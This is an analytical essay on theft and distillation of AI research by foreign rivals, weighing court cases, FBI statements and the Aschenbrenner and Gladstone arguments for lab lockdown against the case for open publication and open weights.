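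Anthropic said that it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment.

The White House made a broader accusation in April. In a memo to federal agencies, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said foreign entities based mainly in China were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts for "industrial-scale" distillation. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the charge.

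Anthropic could see the accounts and the questions, so its claim of heavy, disguised use deserves a fair amount of trust. But it couldn't see what the companies did with the answers or how much their models improved. Sixteen million exchanges might supply most of a model's skill at some tasks or add only a little to what its developer already had. Anthropic also competes with these companies and used the episode to argue for export controls on chips. Still, if its account is right, the copying was on a far larger scale than in any insider case.

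### What the FBI has warned about

Christopher Wray, the FBI's director until January 2025, often warned about Chinese theft but seldom about AI companies in particular. In April 2023 he told a House committee that China's hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if all of those staff worked only on China. He repeated the ratio to another committee in January 2024, but his main subject that day was Chinese hackers hiding in the networks of American water and power utilities to prepare for sabotage in a crisis. Such preparation has little to do with whether anyone is stealing AI research.

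Wray was more specific in October 2023, when he met the intelligence chiefs of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand at Stanford. The group accused China of stealing secrets in several fields, including AI. Wray also worried that AI would help China exploit the huge amount of American data it had already stolen. Only the accusation about stolen AI secrets is relevant to security at the labs.

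Wray did comment on an AI theft after Ding's arrest in March 2024, saying in the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement that the charges showed how far "affiliates" of Chinese companies would go to steal American innovation. His careful wording has held up better than the later claims about espionage because he blamed people connected with companies and not the Chinese state.

The figure people still quote for open cases is older than any of these statements. In early 2022 Wray said that the FBI had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese government attempts to steal information or technology, and opened a new one about every 12 hours. The number covers every industry, so it doesn't show how many cases involved AI. An investigation is also not proof of theft, and some end without charges.

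The FBI issued its 2026 statements alongside individual cases. In the US Department of Justice's release on the jury's conviction of Ding, the FBI's San Francisco division spoke of safeguarding the work of Silicon Valley companies. The head of that office, Sanjay Virmani, said much the same about the three engineers with ties to Iran. These statements confirm that the FBI treats such thefts as a priority, but they include no totals, so outsiders can't use them to judge whether AI theft is rising.

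### From detected cases to total theft

Public cases undercount theft because a company must notice the theft and report it, and prosecutors must find enough evidence to bring charges. OpenAI noticed the forum intrusion but didn't report it, and the public learned of it more than a year later only because people talked to a newspaper. Other intrusions may also have gone unreported.

The companies also tend to catch thieves who give them a reason to look. Apple found Wang's downloads in a check after he left, and Google found most of Ding's only after an outsider told it about his start-up. An employee who stayed for years and took a little at a time would give a company fewer reasons. Cases also become public late. Prosecutors announced Wang's indictment five years after he fled, and the Iran-related charges came two and a half years after Google cut off Ghandali's access. A theft from an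 AI lab in 2026 might not become public until 2030.

Court records can establish only a minimum number of thefts, because they show the thefts that were detected but not what share of all thefts those represent. Ten detected thefts would mean 20 in total if companies detect half of all thefts, and 1,000 if they detect one in a hundred.

No state theft from an AI lab has been proven, but that is hard to interpret for the same reason. There would be no public case if spies had avoided detection or if they had never tried. But American authorities sometimes catch state agents stealing technology. In 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of conspiring to steal aviation secrets from companies including GE Aviation. If Chinese intelligence often stole from AI labs, we would expect an occasional failure like Xu's to surface eventually. None has, which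 is modest evidence against the most extreme claims. This evidence is weaker for recent years because cases take so long to appear.

Official accusations err in the other direction, usually about whom a theft was meant to benefit. Ding's espionage convictions were thrown out, but his theft convictions stood. In October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked Alfozan's arrest to the "global super intelligence race". Six weeks later, the judge said that the government had no spy story. A count based on first press releases will therefore include more state espionage than the courts have found.

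The worst overreach came under the China Initiative, which the Justice Department started in November 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of its cases in December 2021 and found that only about a quarter included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of failing to disclose Chinese affiliations. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, though some of the rest were abroad and out of reach. Nearly 90% of all defendants were of Chinese heritage.

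Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was one of the academics. The FBI first suspected him of spying and kept investigating after it found no evidence of it. In 2020 prosecutors charged him with fraud and false statements, alleging that he had hidden a post at a Beijing university while working on research funded by NASA. At his trial in June 2021 an agent admitted using false information about him, and the jury couldn't agree on a verdict. That September the judge acquitted him on every count, finding that no rational jury could conclude that he had meant to defraud NASA.

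The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, said he had found no bias in the initiative's prosecutions, but grouping them under one name had contributed to a perception of bias. The department had counted Hu's case among its actions against Chinese espionage, although nobody had charged him with stealing anything.

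## Do the cases support locking down labs, restricting publication, or neither?

The cases are a good argument for better everyday security at AI companies and a much weaker one for defences that could stop a foreign state. They have almost no bearing on whether researchers should publish less, although people on both sides cite them.

### The argument for lab lockdown

The best-known version comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who complained to OpenAI's board about its security and whom the company later fired. In June 2024 he published Situational Awareness, a series of essays arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, could arrive by about 2027. His argument for locking down the labs has five premises:

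1. The most advanced AI will give whoever controls it a decisive military advantage.
2. A rival can get that advantage by stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets. The secrets alone could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power.
3. Intelligence agencies are able to steal both, and will make it their top priority once they see what AGI means.
4. The labs protect themselves like ordinary start-ups.
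5. Better security would work, because only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any one breakthrough.

Aschenbrenner lists past operations, such as the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government, to show what intelligence agencies can do. His evidence that the labs are badly protected includes gossip at San Francisco parties and Google DeepMind's rating of its own security as 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. He also quotes Andreessen's post about swiss cheese, without mentioning that Andreessen was ridiculing the idea of nationalising the labs. He cites trading firms as evidence that companies can keep secrets, since they protect methods that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

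He calls Ding's arrest "probably just the tip of the iceberg". In a footnote he adds that Ding easily got past the defences of what was likely the best-protected lab, and that Google caught Ding only because he did other stupid things. The trial evidence about the outside tip-off largely confirmed this.

Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security, made a stronger claim the next year. Its report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), concludes that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and that the US should assume China knows all their algorithmic secrets. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people, most of whom they don't name. Lab employees told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A former OpenAI researcher described two security holes that together would have let someone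 take the company's best weights, and a former intelligence official said that China had obtained unpublished Google research.

Some of this may well be true, and the people who know most can't always speak openly. But readers can't check it, and employees who agree to discuss their lab's bad security are probably more worried than average. Harris and Harris also list Ding's case among the public cases that justify these fears, writing that he "siphoned" secrets to Chinese firms. The jury later heard no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone.

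Their conclusion also fits poorly with how Chinese AI companies use their computing power. If the Chinese government had every American secret and had passed them all on to these companies, they could skip much of their own research. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. Perhaps the government shared the secrets with other companies, but Harris and Harris admit that they have no specific information about who received them.

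### From a careless insider to a foreign state

Google missed most of Ding's uploads for 19 months, even though the trial judge called his theft feeble. It would probably have missed a professional thief too, so the case is evidence that labs are vulnerable to states. But nobody showed that anyone in the Chinese government had asked for the files or received them, so the case isn't evidence that a state was trying to steal them.

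The failures at Google also call for fairly modest remedies, such as acting when an employee's badge and laptop show different locations, or searching the logs for earlier uploads before closing the first inquiry.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner thinks companies could handle ordinary economic espionage by copying the habits of secretive hedge funds. To stop a state's full effort, he wants much more, including data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, researchers working in the secure rooms used for classified material, and sign-off by several people before any code runs. He believes this would be possible only with government help.

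Ding's case supports security at the hedge-fund level. The argument for military-level security depends on the forecast about AGI and on what states have done to other technology companies. Harris and Harris cite a better example for this argument than Ding's case. Chinese state-backed hackers took a cryptographic key from Microsoft and used it to read sensitive data on cloud servers.

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, criticised the forecast and warned that leaders who believe they have three years to win a race could justify almost anything, including nationalising labs and limiting the role of foreign researchers. Much of his argument was that language models can't reason, which looks much weaker now. But he was right that the case for the most drastic measures depends on the forecast.

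### What rivals can learn without stealing

The best argument for restricting publication applies even without espionage, because anyone can legally read a paper or download open weights. A country could therefore prevent every theft and still give away its lead. Publication also reaches every government at once, including those with little ability to steal research.

Aschenbrenner's chapter on lab security includes a historical example of withholding publication. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite might be suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him to keep the result secret, and he reluctantly agreed. A few months later the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite incorrectly and had no published figure to check against. His result helped steer the German project towards heavy water, which Aschenbrenner calls the mistake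 that doomed it. If he is right, withholding one paper set back a rival more than most security programmes do.

AI developers are harder to mislead in this way, because many of them can test an idea once they know that it works. In two examples, secrecy delayed other researchers by months at most. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before it answers. Several labs produced their own reasoning models within months. A small academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with limited public information.

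The Chinese company DeepSeek published three techniques that, according to Harris and Harris, made its training more than ten times as efficient. Harris and Harris are glad it did, but think the US shouldn't share its own techniques in return. This position is coherent as long as Chinese developers keep publishing.

Ding's case can't support any of these arguments, because the trade secrets in it were all unpublished. If Google had blocked every paper its researchers wrote in 2022, Ding would still have had the same files.

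### What Chinese developers gained, and how

Chinese developers are now close behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a benchmark score that an American model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. For open models in general, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about four months in September. The true gap may be wider, because labs hold unreleased models and, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out, Chinese developers' approach to benchmarks makes them look closer than they are.

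These figures weaken the case for banning the release of American model weights, because the best model such a ban would keep from China is about three months behind what China already has.

Published American work helped Chinese developers get this far. Until about 2022, as Aschenbrenner notes, AI researchers published nearly everything, including the basic recipe of training a transformer (the neural network design behind modern language models) on text from the internet. Chinese developers also made extensive use of American open models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Nobody can withdraw that work now, and more recently Chinese labs seem to have built on one another. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* gives a second-hand account in which DeepSeek released a strong base model and the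 other labs closed the remaining gap with further training.

The value of distillation is disputed. Epoch AI guesses that it lets a developer reach nearly the same broad ability with several times less computing power. That is a large saving, but probably not enough to make up for American rivals having ten times as much. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimated in Interconnects the scale of the distillation that Anthropic had reported. He put Moonshot's and MiniMax's share at 150 to 400 billion tokens (word fragments), enough to improve a model meaningfully, and judged DeepSeek's negligible. He doubts that distillation is crucial, because the best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model must learn from its own attempts rather than another model's.

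*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise argues that Chinese progress wouldn't slow much without distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill?* predicts that losing it would be a temporary setback and would hurt small independent labs most. CyberScoop reported that in July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot, one of those labs, of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. If the accusation is true, distillation may matter most to Moonshot, which now leads in open weights.

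The rest is Chinese developers' own research. DeepSeek has invented widely admired ways to save computing power, and Lambert thinks Chinese labs' reinforcement learning systems are excellent. Nobody has measured how much each source contributed. But the leading American labs now publish so little of their best work that new papers are unlikely to be the reason Chinese developers are three months behind instead of a year.

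Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but predicted that they would leak methods such as reinforcement learning. Chinese labs did catch up quickly on reinforcement learning. That could be a sign of theft, but those labs may also have worked out the method themselves once they knew from o1 that it was possible. No public case helps to decide between the two explanations.

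### "They have it anyway"

In a March 2024 post, Andreessen used the fear of spies to defend openness, and others have since made the argument seriously. In his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg argued that rival states would probably steal closed models anyway, so closing them would mostly deprive start-ups, universities and small businesses of access. In 2026 Ben Horowitz added that closing American models had given China the lead in open-source AI, according to the episode summary from Horowitz and colleagues.

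Chinese open models have spread. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among scientific papers that used a single family of models, 61% of the open-weight choices in 2026 were Chinese. This fits Horowitz's story, but scientists may also have picked the Chinese models because they were good and free. Horowitz and Zuckerberg also have money at stake, and Zuckerberg's position has changed with Meta's plans. In 2025 he wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). A year later he released new open weights and complained about American restrictions that help foreign labs (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026).

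Horowitz and Gladstone start from nearly the same premise, that the labs can't or don't keep secrets from China, but draw opposite conclusions. The cases don't establish that premise, since there is no sign that any Chinese company used even Ding's files.

Even if some secrets leak, a lab can still benefit if fewer leak or they leak later. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would leave time to make advanced AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would mean a reckless race. The present gap of about three months is closer to the shorter lead, so on his view even a modest delay would be valuable. A stolen secret also goes to one thief, who has reason to keep it from others, whereas published weights go to everyone. This reply seems right to me for weights and algorithmic secrets.

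### Would these measures have stopped the thefts?

The table applies three measures to Ding and three of the other cases.

| Case | Narrower file access | Staff vetting | Review before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google | Partly: he needed many of the files for his job | Not at hiring; a later check might have found his job at Rongshu | No |
| Weibao Wang, Apple | Perhaps: few engineers need a project's entire source code | Not before the first alleged theft; a later check might have found his contract with another company | No |
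| Hacker in OpenAI's forum | It would have limited the loss if OpenAI had split up the discussions | No: the hacker was an outsider | No |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | No: prosecutors accuse him of recording speech | Perhaps, if a check had found the Saudi attempts to recruit him | No |

Access limits did some good at Google. Two days after Ding resigned, he tried to open several internal documents, and the system blocked some of them, according to The Wire China. Vetting at hiring would have done little, because Ding and Wang found their other employers after they joined. Repeated checks for outside jobs look more useful.

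Review before publication fails in every row, but these are all thefts, and whatever rivals gain from reading papers never produces a court case.

### What each measure costs

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner supposes that strict security slows a lab by 10%, and argues that the country is better off keeping its secrets and moving at 90% of the speed. The 10% is only an illustration, and the strictest measures could slow a lab far more. They would also slow safety research, because much of it consists of testing the newest models in ways that isolation makes difficult.

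The greater harm may be to hiring. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at leading labs were born abroad, many of them in China. Harris and Harris describe how the Chinese state puts pressure on people through their relatives. They want intense vetting, but also a wider route for clearing foreign researchers. Vetting for outside jobs and undisclosed payments is different from suspicion based on ancestry, which would fall mostly on people who have stolen nothing. The China Initiative shows the harm such suspicion can do.

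Restricting publication harms a different group, outside researchers. They can't check a method they haven't seen, and those who study the inner workings of models need the weights. In July 2026, 35 companies including Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz warned Washington against restricting open models too much, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that such models improve safety and security, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path?*. Many of these companies profit from open models, but the need for outside scrutiny doesn't depend on their motives.

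American developers would also lose if Chinese developers stopped publishing in response. Epoch AI says the big labs still follow the academic literature and can copy open models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its own model.

Legal limits on publication would also add little at the labs with the most to protect. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that these labs had already stopped publishing their advances. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from users, and Google began hiding Gemini's, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. New rules would therefore mainly affect universities and companies that release open weights. Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The Trump administration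 instead condemned distillation while defending open weights, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

### Know-how that leaves with people

Ding told Rongshu's chairman that knowledge, unlike documents, isn't confidential once a person has left the job. This is true of general skills, but a memorised trade secret remains confidential.

The line is hard to enforce in practice. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single algorithmic insight could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Monitoring uploads would not detect that conversation. Keeping teams apart would reduce what each person knows, but it would also slow the work.

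Rivals can use the author lists on papers to find people to recruit. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. Leaving names off papers would make this harder, though professional networks would still reveal many of them.

So far the US has mostly won the competition for Chinese AI researchers. Epoch AI reports that the vast majority of those who go to American institutions stay, and that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. A lab that treated its Chinese staff as suspects would give them a reason to leave for a company like ByteDance.
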